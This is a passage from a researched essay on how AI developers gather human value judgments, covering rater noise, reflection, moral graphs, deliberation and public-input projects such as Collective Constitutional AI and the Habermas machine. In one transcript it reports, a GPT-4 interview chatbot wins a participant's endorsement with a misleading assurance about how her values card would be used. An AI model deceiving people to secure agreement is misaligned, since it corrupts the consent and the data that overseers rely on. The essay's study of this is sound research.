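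In these experiments, the researchers knew which labels they had corrupted. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that real errors depend on the item, because complex or ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. It classifies 39% of the comparisons in Anthropic's dataset as noisy, compared with 1.4% in a safety dataset from Peking University. Nobody asked Anthropic's workers to judge the same comparisons again, so we can't tell from these figures which choices they would have changed.

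*PrefMoE* (2026) comes closer to real conditions because its original labels contained ordinary disagreement among 100 crowdworkers. Its reward model has several specialised parts and learns how much to use each for a given comparison. This made it more robust when the researchers flipped additional labels. However, the workers were judging how simulated bodies moved, which involves far less conflict between values than judging harm does.

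A developer could avoid assuming a single correct answer by training a separate reward model for each rater. Ghafouri and colleagues object that a model can be personalised to someone's preference only if that preference is stable. The kidney studies support this objection, since models of individual participants made many more mistakes about those whose answers were unstable. Rater-specific training is most promising for raters who disagree with one another but are each consistent. Developers can find those raters only by repeating some questions.

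Reward models can also match ratings too closely, copying raters' errors along with their values. Buyl and colleagues studied the Anthropic and Peking University data to see which principles raters favoured when principles conflicted, and how often raters chose against the principles for no apparent reason. They found that these arbitrary choices were frequent, and that reward models trained on the data could closely reproduce the raters' priorities. The language models trained with those reward models did not reliably adopt the same priorities, so some of the values and errors that a reward model learns from ratings may not carry over to the system people use.

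## Helping individuals reflect before they judge

A developer could help each rater form a better judgment instead of correcting hasty ratings with statistics. Ines rated the same reply about disabling a smoke alarm at 80 in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. She might settle on one answer if she had time to think, knew why people disable alarms, and had to explain what worried her. That answer would be a considered judgment, which is one she made calmly, with enough time and the relevant information, and still endorses on reflection. Such judgments take much longer to collect than quick ratings, so a developer needs a reason to give them more weight.

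### Considered judgments and ideal advisors

The philosopher John Rawls built his method in ethics on considered judgments. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. A person then looks for principles that would explain the remaining judgments. If a principle conflicts with a judgment, she revises whichever she is less willing to keep, and she continues until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. In a 1951 paper, he had also required considered judgments to be stable, meaning that competent people had reached the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places.

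Suppose a rater calls instructions for picking a door lock harmful and instructions for cutting a bicycle lock harmless. Asked why, she says that a reply is harmful if it helps thieves more than owners. She then realises that the bicycle instructions are probably harmful by that standard too, and that she excused them because she once lost her own key. Whether she changes her rating or her principle, she will base her later answers about locks on a principle she has thought through. Her ratings would then come closer to expressing a value, because she would be applying the same principle to many of them.

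Other philosophers appeal to the advice of a better-informed version of the person. In 1986, Peter Railton described a traveller named Lonnie who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew all about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so in Railton's view clear fluids are good for him. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reason to do what a fully rational version of themselves would want them to do in their actual circumstances. He expected fully rational people to converge on the same desires.

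David Sobel objected in 1994 that facts alone don't let an advisor compare two ways of life, because she would also have to know what living each one is like. If she tried them one after another, the earlier lives would affect how she experienced the later ones, and some lives depend on not knowing the alternatives. Forgetting each life before starting the next wouldn't help much, since she would have to remember them all together to compare them. Connie Rosati added in 1995 that anyone who had absorbed so much information might have become a very different person, and it isn't obvious why the original person should accept her advice.

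Harm raters face a smaller version of this problem, even though they don't have to compare whole lives. Maya came to see replies about safer drug use as harmless after volunteering at a clinic. If she had spent those months with parents whose children had died of overdoses, she might have become more certain that the replies were harmful. In both cases she would be informed, calm and sincere. An ideal advisor would learn everything the clinic and the parents could teach, but a real person learns things in some order and stops at some point. Rawls declined to investigate whether different people would reach the same equilibrium. If they wouldn't, a developer could learn which judgments each person stands by and still not know whose to follow.

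The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a similar ideal, "coherent extrapolated volition", in which an AI system would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, object that such a system would treat people as black boxes and have to guess at their values. They would rather help people spell out their values themselves, so it matters how reflection affects people's judgments.

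### When people stop to think

The simplest method is to tell raters to think carefully. Philosophers have tested this method because of a dispute about their own field. Experiments had shown that irrelevant details influence people's judgments about thought experiments, and some philosophers replied that only careful judgments count. Critics call this reply the reflection defense.

For *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They made half of the participants wait at least 15 seconds before answering each question, and told them to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to imagine other versions of the case and other ways of describing it.

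Everyone rated two dilemmas about a runaway boxcar, in random order, from "extremely morally good" to "extremely morally bad". They then answered two questions modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, one worded as lives saved and the other as deaths.

Order and wording influenced the philosophers' answers at least as much as the other academics', and the instructions and delay didn't reduce either effect. The effects were no smaller among people who already knew these problems, claimed expertise in them, or said they'd had a stable opinion beforehand. So a rater's statement that her mind is made up isn't strong evidence that she would have given the same rating under another wording. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, reports that later research has confirmed the findings about philosophers.

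Reflection might even preserve the effects of the order in which someone considers cases. In an experiment published in 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of two cases affected whether people judged them alike. It also affected whether philosophers later endorsed the doctrine of double effect, which treats killing someone as a means to save others as worse than killing someone as a side effect. The evidence was tentative, since order didn't affect every principle they tested, and it affected a different one among non-philosophers. But someone seeking reflective equilibrium could easily adjust a principle to fit a judgment that she wouldn't have made if she had seen the cases in the reverse order.

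Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *On Second Thought*, from five studies with more than 1,800 participants in total. People prompted to reflect carefully judged philosophical cases the same way as people in ordinary experimental conditions. The studies could have missed small differences. Even if they were equally large and each compared only two groups, each group would have had about 180 people, and a shift of five percentage points could easily have looked like chance.

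The 15-second delay may have been too short for much reflection, but that objection is weaker for specialists, who had presumably thought about these dilemmas for years. More importantly, neither the delay nor the expertise gave anyone a new fact or a second description of the same problem. Participants who read about lives saved in the disease question read about deaths in a different disaster, so they never saw both wordings of the same problem. Someone who did could work out that saving 200 of 800 people means letting 600 die.

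Giving raters a timer and asking them to be careful probably won't help much. In the repeated kidney study described earlier, Keswani and colleagues found that slower answers were, if anything, slightly less stable. In more demanding methods, people give their reasons and answer questions about them.

### What reasons reveal about a choice

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 Americans about who should receive a kidney. They asked which facts about patients mattered and why, and then discussed three choices, each between two patients. Two of the choices came from Boerstler and colleagues' retests, where many people had changed their answers. Both were divisive again, splitting the interviewees 14 to 6 and 12 to 8.

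People who cared about the same fact often had different reasons. Some prioritized patients who had waited longest because they probably needed the kidney most urgently, some because they had suffered longest on dialysis, and others because it was their turn. Some counted past drinking against a patient because it suggested he would neglect the new kidney, and others because they thought he was partly responsible for his illness.

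Suppose two participants both pass over a heavy drinker for a kidney, one to protect the organ and the other because they hold him responsible for his drinking. If the next patient used to drink heavily but has been sober for ten years, the first participant no longer has much reason to pass him over, but the second still does. A model trained only on their earlier, identical choices couldn't predict that they would disagree.

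Ten of the 20 interviewees used cutoffs or similar rules. One considered whether a patient had any children but not how many, reasoning that losing a parent was an enormous loss whether there was one child or two. Others ignored small differences in waiting time, or counted waiting time only once it reached about five years. Many models of moral preferences add up facts using a fixed weight for each, so they would misrepresent these people even if every answer were stable.

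While explaining their reasoning, four people changed their minds about which facts mattered. One had said that a patient's future working hours shouldn't count, then used them as a sign of quality of life when comparing two patients. Six expressed uncertainty, and some said that more information could change their decision. If a questionnaire leaves out the ages of a patient's children, someone may imagine toddlers one day and teenagers the next, and choose differently although her values haven't changed. A harm rater's judgment of a question about self-harm can change in the same way if she imagines a nurse asking it one day and a person in danger the next.

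Interviewees' explanations aren't a perfect record of how they decided. Most said they weighed different factors but couldn't give exact weights, and many described the policy they would recommend instead of the method they had used. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that unmentioned considerations may have influenced people's decisions. An explanation that someone constructs during an interview can depend on the moment as much as a rating does.

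### From an interview to a moral graph

Klingefjord and colleagues designed an interview that produces guidance for an AI system instead of ratings. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well, not just useful. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the quiet reflects what she values about the evening.

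Participants began by picking one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. A Christian girl considering an abortion asked what to do, a parent asked how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, and a third user asked about the weapons that rioters used on 6 January 2021. A GPT-4 chatbot then asked participants what ChatGPT should consider when answering. If a participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good thing the rule protected, when they had faced a similar choice, or what someone they admired would pay attention to.

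GPT-4 turned each participant's answers into a "values card" with a title, a one-line instruction and a short list of things to attend to. Under a card called "Igniting Curiosity", for example, ChatGPT should look for signs of real curiosity in the user and for chances to lead them towards a passion. Participants could ask for changes to their card until they were satisfied. The software merged cards that seemed to express the same value.

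Next, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another. In one story, a person who wanted to instil discipline realised that the point had been to foster a sense of achievement, and that curiosity could do this better. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person in each had become wiser, meaning that the new value clarified what had mattered about the old one or balanced it with other concerns. If a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The arrows and cards together form the moral graph.

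To find the leading values, they used PageRank, the method Google first used to rank web pages. In a simplified version, every value starts with one point and passes 85% of its total to the value that people consider wiser. Suppose people judge value A wiser than three other values, and value D wiser than A. A's total is 1 + 0.85 × 3 = 3.55, and D's is 1 + 0.85 × 3.55, or about 4.02. D comes first, although people judged it wiser than only one other value, because it receives most of A's points. This makes sense if support for one value should carry over to a value judged wiser. But it also means that a single doubtful story, the one leading from A to D, can decide which value comes first.

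The trial involved 500 people, chosen to match the US population by age, sex and politics. The median participant took 15 minutes, and 97% ended up with a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle, which the researchers left out when ranking the values. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. When they saw their own value next to one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, 89% agreed that their value's position was fair.

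These figures show that people were willing to accept the outcome, which many ratings projects never check, but GPT-4 may still have influenced it. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to make each change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and they call for more study of how far a convincing story can sway people. A developer could test this by giving half the participants the opposite story, from curiosity to discipline. If a majority also approved of that story, the arrow would reflect how the story was told.

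One transcript shows how an interview can produce an endorsement that means less than it seems to. A participant first wrote that abortion was murder, and after several questions the chatbot gave her a card about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She objected that encouraging Muslims or Buddhists in their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that her card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", and she eventually accepted it for fellow Christians only. But the project's purpose was to build a shared guide for an AI system, so her agreement depended on a misleading assurance.

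Klingefjord and colleagues also tested whether the cards would apply to new situations. They showed each participant cards from the question that participant had chosen, mixed with cards from the other two, and asked which would be wise to use. Participants picked 38.2% of the cards written for their own question and 38.3% of the others. The researchers consider this a sign that the cards generalise, but people who chose whatever sounded admirable, without thinking much about the situation, would have produced the same result.

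There was some evidence, though only from one value on one question, that relevant experience mattered. In 60 conversations, participants said they'd had or considered an abortion. Their most common value, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of those conversations. It rose to the top of the PageRank results as more people took part, but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes.

Training a model on a moral graph still requires ratings of how well each reply fits the relevant card. Klingefjord and colleagues suggest using either human raters or a language model for this. The raters would apply a written standard, as in Coyne's first role, but one that members of the public had helped write.

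### A reward model for one person

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) used reflection to build a separate reward model for each person. In their first study, 21 people from the University of Waterloo watched a simulated farm where a blue agent collected apples near other agents' orchards. Each participant judged whether the blue agent was behaving respectfully.

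The software first sorted examples of the agent's behaviour into groups and showed the participant a typical example from each. She said whether the behaviour was respectful and why. The language model GPT-3.5 then guessed which features she was relying on, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, and suggested others she might consider. After responding to the guesses and suggestions, she could revise her earlier answers, which seven of the 21 participants did.

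After that, the software looked for the example whose label it was least able to predict. It measured its uncertainty as

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

If the model gave the two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, U was 0.2. If it gave them 0.55 and 0.45, U was 0.9. The participant judged and explained the example with the highest U. The language model then used the whole conversation to guide its judgments of new behaviour.

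Finally, each participant labelled 50 more examples without help. Blair and colleagues used 20 of them to test the reflective model and the alternatives, and the other 30 to train ordinary neural networks. They repeated the experiment with nine people and a different task, in which a self-driving car had to hit one group or another.

| Method | Accuracy, respectful behaviour | Accuracy, car dilemmas |
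|---|---|---|
| Reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Examples and explanations without the dialogue | 59% | 53% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from one person | 59% | 79% |
| Network trained on 30 labels from every person | 48% | 77% |

Guessing would score about 50%. The dialogue helped in both studies, but the second had only nine people, so the size of its gain is very uncertain (between 4 and 27 points). The dialogue worked better than ordinary labels when people disagreed about what respect meant, but clearly worse in the car study, where they agreed more. It also took longer, with people in the car study spending over 18 minutes on the dialogue, compared with about seven minutes for 30 labels at the speed they worked.

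Blair and colleagues conclude that reflection helps people communicate their preferences, but there are other possible explanations for the better predictions. The dialogue gave the language model more text about each person, which could help even without any reflection. Participants also labelled the test examples after the dialogue, so the dialogue could have changed the labels as well as the predictions. Several participants said in interviews that the suggested features had led them to revise their idea of respect. If GPT-3.5 suggests that littering matters, and a participant starts marking littering as disrespectful, the model will predict her labels better partly because it influenced them.

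That influence isn't necessarily bad. A friend can also change someone's mind by pointing out something relevant, and that person may be grateful. To tell help from steering, the researchers could have also collected labels before the dialogue and given different participants different suggestions. If people adopted whichever features appeared in the model's suggestions, their considered judgments would depend on how they reached them, which is the problem that worried critics of ideal advisors.

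### Choosing the next question

Asking about the most uncertain example is a form of active learning, in which software uses a person's earlier answers to choose the next question. This can save a lot of time. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* that it depends on three assumptions: the person's preferences are stable and don't depend on the order of the questions, the software uses a suitable kind of model, and the person's answers contain little noise.

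Suppose Ines considers a reply about lock-picking harmful if its level of detail is above 70 on a 100-point scale. The software asks about a reply at 50, then one at 75, and keeps halving the remaining range. Five correct answers narrow her cutoff to a range about three points wide. But if she slips on the first question and calls the reply at 50 harmful, every later question will be about a reply below 50. She will correctly call each one harmless, and the software will put her cutoff just under 50. If she has a 10% chance of slipping on each answer, she has a 41% chance of slipping at least once in five answers.

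Randomly chosen questions would locate her cutoff more slowly, but later answers about replies between 50 and 70 would expose the mistake. A more careful adaptive method can allow for errors if it assumes a realistic error rate. But its questions concentrate on close calls, where people waver most.

When Keswani and colleagues simulated people who violated the assumptions, active learning sometimes did no better than random questions, or did worse. It still worked when people's answers were only slightly unstable and the software's model roughly matched how they decided. The kidney interviews give some reason to doubt that the model would match. If it adds the same amount to a patient's claim for every additional child, the software will choose questions to measure that amount, and those questions may never reveal that the person only cares whether the patient has any children.

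### Whether reflective judgments last

None of these experiments shows that reflection raises test-retest stability. Klingefjord and colleagues measured whether people endorsed their values cards, and Blair and colleagues measured how well a model predicted labels that people gave just after a dialogue. A developer can't infer from either result what the same people would say a month later. Blair and colleagues cite consumer research in which reflection made people's stated preferences more stable, but knowing what one wants to buy may be easier than judging how much a reply would harm strangers.

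To test whether reflection makes ratings more stable, researchers could randomly assign raters to give quick ratings or to reflect first, then have both groups judge the same replies again a month later by the same method. With about 1,000 repeated ratings in each group, spread over many raters, they could probably detect a rise in self-agreement from 74%, the figure for offensive texts, to 80%. Comparing people's answers before and after reflection would be the wrong test, because reflection is supposed to change some answers, as it did for four of the 20 kidney interviewees. A useful method could therefore make people less consistent with their first impressions.

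Raters who have written down a principle may also repeat it from memory even if they no longer believe it. In the second session, researchers should therefore show raters new replies that test the principle and ask whether they would keep it. They could also vary which considerations each rater hears first. If raters who started from different considerations still gave similar ratings a month later, a developer would have much better evidence that reflection had uncovered something the raters already valued.

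## Group deliberation about how AI should behave

Deliberation means exchanging reasons before judging or voting. A rater who reflects alone can draw only on her own experience. Maya's view of advice on safer drug use came from her experience at a clinic, but in a group she could also have heard from a nurse and a bereaved parent. Deliberation can supply missing facts and correct misreadings, but people in groups also give in because they are outnumbered, tired or shy.

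### Raters who discuss their labels

In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (2018), Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues studied discussion among 316 Mechanical Turk workers. Some judged whether product reviews were sarcastic. Others judged whether a sentence said that someone had lived or died in a particular place, a question with clear written guidelines. After labelling texts alone, workers joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They argued by text chat in two rounds, an hour apart. Each then privately chose a label again or marked the case "irresolvable". A case counted as resolved only if everyone still in the group chose the same label.

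The study doesn't report the overall share of cases that discussion resolved, but one of its tests allows a partial estimate. Of 136 groups that began split two against one, either 63 or 73 ended up unanimously behind the original majority (46% or 54%). The reported statistic is consistent with both counts. In the remaining groups, the dissenter persuaded the other two or the group stayed divided. Discussion therefore resolved at least 46% of these cases.

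Groups resolved fewer cases when members thought the answer depended on taste, the definition was fuzzy or the text contained contradictory evidence. Dependence on taste had the largest effect. Under the fitted model, a case with a 70% chance of resolution when nobody in the group called it subjective would have about a 21% chance when everybody did. Judgments of harm often have all three features.

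These workers had some reason to conform, because the researchers offered each of them an extra 50 cents whenever the whole group chose the expert's answer. But two smaller comparison groups suggest that arguments mattered too. In one, 24 workers only reconsidered their labels, and in the other, 26 saw how the rest of their group had voted but couldn't discuss it. Workers who talked became detectably more accurate on the factual task, but neither comparison group did. *Cicero* (2019), a similar system in which workers argued live, raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points on the same kind of task, compared with 6.8 points for an earlier system that showed workers general justifications.

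Those gains came on questions with known answers. Raters discussing toxicity have no answer key, so researchers usually report agreement instead. For *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025), two annotators labelled 300 sentences from reviews of scientific papers, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and changed their labels if they wished. Their kappa rose from 0.60 to 0.92, meaning disagreement fell from 40% to 8% of the level expected by chance. If the overall share of "toxic" labels stayed about the same, discussion resolved roughly four in five disagreements.

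The annotators spent much of that discussion making a rule. They decided, for instance, that a forceful word generally counts as assertive rather than toxic if removing it would weaken the criticism. Either annotator could have followed this rule without agreeing with it. As with BeaverTails, agreement may have risen because people adopted a common definition, and nobody asked them afterwards for their own opinion.

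How a project handles the remaining disagreements also affects how much agreement its data seem to contain. *BenSyc* (2026), a benchmark of Bengali conversations, removed examples that were still uncertain after long discussion. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) kept such examples and labeled them "No consensus". It used a separate label, "Cannot say", when annotators agreed that the recording didn't contain enough information. Its annotators usually reached a consensus, but a developer who wants to know where people's values conflict needs the cases where they didn't.

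### Changing one's mind or giving way

A criminal jury's verdict can differ from what many of its members think. In *A Jury of One*, Waters and Hans analysed answers from nearly 3,500 jurors. They report that only about 6% of criminal juries fail to reach a verdict, but more than a third of jurors said they would have reached a different verdict from their jury's if deciding alone. A researcher who saw only the verdicts would greatly overestimate how many jurors had changed their minds during the discussion.

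For this reason, Schaekermann's private final labels are better evidence than a group verdict. But a worker may still repeat the group's label in private because she trusts the others, wants the bonus or hopes to finish. Asking her to judge a new case where the same argument applies would help show whether it persuaded her. If she was persuaded that a review was sarcastic because its praise was absurdly specific, she should notice the same kind of praise in another review.

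*Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?* (Hu, Whiting and Bernstein, 2021) reports something close to a retest for groups. The researchers reconvened the same online juries to judge similar cases, changing members' pseudonyms so that they wouldn't realise they had met before. The juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened whatever majority each jury began with. When the researchers combined members' views without discussion, consistency fell.

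A group can give steady answers because its members reinforce a shared first impression. Suppose three of five raters in one group initially find a lock-picking reply harmful, while only two of five do in another. If discussion strengthens the majority view in each group, the first will call the reply harmful in both January and June, and the second will call it harmless both times. Each group would pass a retest, but the label would depend on who was in the group. The remedy is to give the same item to many separate groups. Schaekermann and colleagues had up to 16 groups discuss the ten most ambiguous texts from each task, but didn't report how often the groups reached the same answer.

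### Asking communities and the public

When people discuss individual labels, the developer still sets the question and the categories. Several exercises have instead asked people how an AI system should behave in general. Only some of these exercises let participants hear one another's reasons.

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study, recruited 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. A language model wrote conversations between a user and a chatbot on themes suggested by experts on hateful speech. Participants rated six to nine conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and gave reasons. They then discussed the conversations by video for 90 minutes, in groups of four to six with a professional moderator, and anonymously rated each one again.

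In one conversation, a user from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship for a computer science doctorate. The chatbot first says the user is probably eligible, then reverses itself after learning that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years. A participant objected that the chatbot shouldn't discourage someone so quickly when cost could be a major obstacle to further study. One participant wanted it to admit that it couldn't judge and to suggest somewhere that could. A numerical rating would have recorded only that the reply was inappropriate.

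Two of the researchers turned participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked the wording. The team included a rule even if only one of the two had noted it, so a rule could rest on a single participant's remark, and its inclusion doesn't show that a group agreed to it. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that the process was "not fully deliberative", since they didn't ask participants to reach a consensus. They collected people's ratings in the survey and again at the end of the discussion, but they don't report in the article how the ratings changed.

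Only about 11% of the topics in these rules concerned avoiding harm, compared with 31% in the rules for Anthropic's Claude and 73% in those for Meta's Llama 2. Participants asked more often for impartial answers, which made up 21% of their topics and none of Claude's or Llama 2's. The communities may have had different priorities from developers, but the researchers had also left out very toxic conversations, partly to protect participants. People shown mostly borderline answers have less reason to propose rules against bomb instructions.

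Bergman and colleagues didn't train a model on the rules. Their method has influenced other work, including *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), which combines community material with expert judgment to test health chatbots.

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a joint project of Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, used public input to train a model. About 1,000 Americans voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how an AI should behave, using a website called Polis. They could also add statements for others to vote on, but couldn't reply to one another.

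Polis sorts participants into groups with similar voting patterns. The project favoured statements that did well in every group, using a score that multiplies the groups' levels of agreement:

score = product, over all groups, of (number who agree + 1) / (number who vote + 2)

Suppose two groups of 98 people vote on two statements. In each group, 69 people agree with the first statement, which scores 0.70 × 0.70, or 0.49. The second has the support of 97 people in one group and 41 in the other, and scores 0.98 × 0.42, or 0.41. Both statements have 138 supporters, but the first ranks higher because its support is evenly split between the groups. The score is useful for finding common ground, but it also tends to exclude principles that one group cares about strongly and the other rejects, so the resulting document gives the least guidance on the issues that most divide the public.

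The researchers merged overlapping statements and rewrote them as instructions for choosing between two replies. They then trained one model on this public constitution and another on a constitution written at Anthropic, using an AI system to compare the replies. Anthropic's account, *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), reports that the public's principles partly agreed with its in-house principles and partly differed from them. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well as the other on language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. This suggests that public input needn't make a model worse, but it doesn't establish that the participants' views were considered or lasting, because they voted only once.

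In *Community Models*, the Collective Intelligence Project later called this "a deliberative process" and developed a version that any community could use with an open model. Clicking "agree" on a stranger's conclusion involves much less than hearing why the stranger believes it, though participants may well have reflected on statements they hadn't thought of themselves. The OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes a similar project, OpenAI's first pilot with the same organisation. It used a survey to which participants could add ideas, and produced a ranked list of the public's worries about AI.

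Deliberative polls, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, involve much more discussion. Organisers survey a random sample of the public, give them balanced briefing materials, have them talk in moderated small groups and question experts, and then survey them again. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran an online poll on how chatbots should give advice and behave towards users, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After deliberating, majorities in all four countries accepted chatbots that act like humans, provided that users know they're talking to an AI. The poll gave Meta policy advice, but its results don't show what changes to a model followed. In 2025, the Stanford lab announced another forum with several companies, this time about AI agents.

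In August 2025, OpenAI again sought public input, comparing the views of about 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants in several countries ranked alternative replies to value-laden prompts and explained their choices. OpenAI looked for conflicts between the rankings and the document, turned some of them into proposed changes, and adopted some of the proposals. Public opinion could therefore influence later models through the Spec, but OpenAI decided which opinions to act on. Participants gave their reasons to OpenAI but not to each other, so the exercise collected individual judgments rather than the results of group deliberation.

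| Exercise | Did participants exchange reasons? | What came out | How it reached a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| STELA | Yes, in moderated groups | 38 rules written by researchers | No training reported |
| Collective Constitutional AI | No, they voted on statements | A public constitution | Anthropic trained a model on it |
| Meta and Stanford's poll | Yes, in moderated groups | Opinions before and after | As advice to the company |
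| OpenAI's collective alignment | No, they ranked replies alone | Proposed changes to the Model Spec | Through the changes OpenAI adopted |

The results of the exercises with the most discussion could be used least directly to train a model. Developers can put the results of a vote on short statements into training almost unchanged, but researchers first have to interpret the transcripts of a 90-minute conversation.

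### The Habermas machine

Another approach is to have an AI system do the interpreting and let participants correct it. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) describes such a system, built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that political decisions get their legitimacy from a free exchange of reasons.

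Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then drafts many possible group statements from these opinions. A separate reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts. The software combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule that can choose a winner even when one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Finally, participants write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system uses these to produce revised statements for them to judge.

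Unlike crowdworkers in ordinary RLHF, who never see what a reward model has learned from their choices, these participants could read the result and object to it.

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators, who were themselves participants and could earn a bonus for writing statements the group liked. People preferred the machine's statement about 56% of the time. According to DeepMind's summary, participants across the whole project, 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, found the machine's statements more informative, clear and unbiased than the human ones. The preference is real but modest, and it is weak evidence of how the machine would do against a professional mediator.

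Groups were also less divided after using the machine. Groups whose members only read one another's opinions showed no such change, so answering the question twice or learning what others think can't alone explain the convergence. It might come from hearing minority objections in a form the majority could accept or, since support for the majority position grew, equally from reading a fluent statement that presents one position as the group's. Participants gave their views soon after the process, when either influence would have been recent.

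Critics object to treating deliberation as a search for statements with high approval. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises work by Volpe, Oleart and Palomo Hernández, who warn that a system designed to maximise agreement can turn deliberation into a product and lose what made the process legitimate. *Computation and Deliberation*, on the Communications of the ACM's blog, praises the experiments but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic discussion. Participants in the Habermas machine experiments addressed the machine, never each other, and could leave without answering anyone's argument.

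The machine is also limited by what participants know. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that it doesn't inform people and looks only for common ground among those who are already informed. If Ana and Ben disagree about lock-picking because neither knows how burglars get into houses, the machine could write a well-worded compromise between their guesses. A deliberative poll would first give them figures on how burglars get in.

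### Whether discussion makes judgments better

In *The Law of Group Polarization* (1999), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a common finding that, after discussion, members of a group tend to move further in the direction they already favoured. This happens partly because people want the others to think well of them, and partly because a group leaning one way can think of more arguments for that side. Suppose five raters give a reply harm ratings of 60, 65, 70, 75 and 80, which average 70. If they all settle on 85 after discussion, they have both converged and polarised, but an agreement score would be the same as if they had all settled on 70 and only converged.

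Polarisation can be reasonable, since a group may become more confident because it has heard good arguments. It is more worrying when everyone starts on the same side. Each of STELA's groups shared a demographic background, so its members could have reinforced common assumptions. But Sunstein sees value in separate groups, because people with little power may develop views there that they would not voice in a mixed group. A developer who held separate discussions first and mixed ones later could see which conclusions people still hold after outsiders question them.

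Deliberative polls guard against polarisation in several ways. They recruit a varied sample, provide arguments on more than one side, use moderators, don't require a group decision and collect final answers privately. Sunstein himself cites these features as a reason such polls can avoid polarisation. The online juries that Hu and colleagues studied had fewer of these protections, so their result may not hold for every kind of discussion.

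One person can also dominate a discussion. In Schaekermann's study, groups were more likely to resolve a case when one member did much of the writing, and on the factual task those groups were more likely to resolve it correctly. Perhaps that member had noticed the decisive detail and explained it to the others. On a question of value, however, nobody can check whether the person who talked most was right. A confident rater could win over a group about advice on self-harm while someone with relevant experience stayed silent. Moderators can invite quieter people to speak, and Tessler's software uses every written opinion, though people who write well may still have an advantage.

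*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), a later essay by the team behind the Habermas machine, describes Fishkin's three-way trade-off between participation, equality and deliberation. A mass vote includes everyone on equal terms but involves no deliberation. An open online forum allows discussion and wide access, but organised interests can dominate it. A deliberative poll gives people an equal voice and time to deliberate, but is hard to extend to large numbers. The essay suggests that AI mediation could ease this trade-off.

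### The organisers' influence

Someone has to choose what a group discusses. STELA's researchers selected the conversations, OpenAI selected the prompts and replies, and the organisers of Collective Constitutional AI supplied the first statements on Polis. These choices can influence the answers, just as the wording of a rating task can, and adding participants won't remove that influence. Letting people add their own statements helps, as does a briefing that advocates of opposing views have approved.

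An AI mediator adds another risk because it writes the text that everyone votes on. Even if it is impartial between the participants, it may tend toward bland or familiar phrasing that its training rewarded. The simplest check would be to give the same written opinions to several mediators, some of them human, and see whether groups endorse the same position. If they don't, the choice of mediator has affected the outcome.

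Alternatively, a mediator could report the disagreement. Polis already displays the groups it finds. *Habermolt* (2026) mentions work on choosing a small set of statements that represents participants' opinions in proportion to their numbers. A developer given three statements, with the share of people behind each, would know more about the public's values than one given a compromise that most people found acceptable. The developer would still have to decide which statement a single model should follow.

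### Cost

STELA paid its 44 participants $150 each, or $6,600 in total, and each group discussed six to nine conversations. That is about $90 to $140 for each conversation a group discussed, not counting the cost of moderators and experts. At the 50 cents per rating in Ghafouri and colleagues' example, the payments for one such discussion would buy roughly 180 to 275 quick ratings. A developer can't hold such discussions about tens of thousands of replies.

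Groups don't need to deliberate about every item, though. *Venire* (2024), a system for volunteer moderators of online communities, predicts which cases moderators will disagree on and sends only those to a panel. On a large set of toxicity ratings, sending a third of cases achieved nearly the same consistency as sending them all. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) reduces the work further by having participants discuss one disputed example and then write a guideline for similar ones, so one discussion can settle many later labels. The people who apply the guideline are raters in Coyne's first role, because they extend a judgment others have made.

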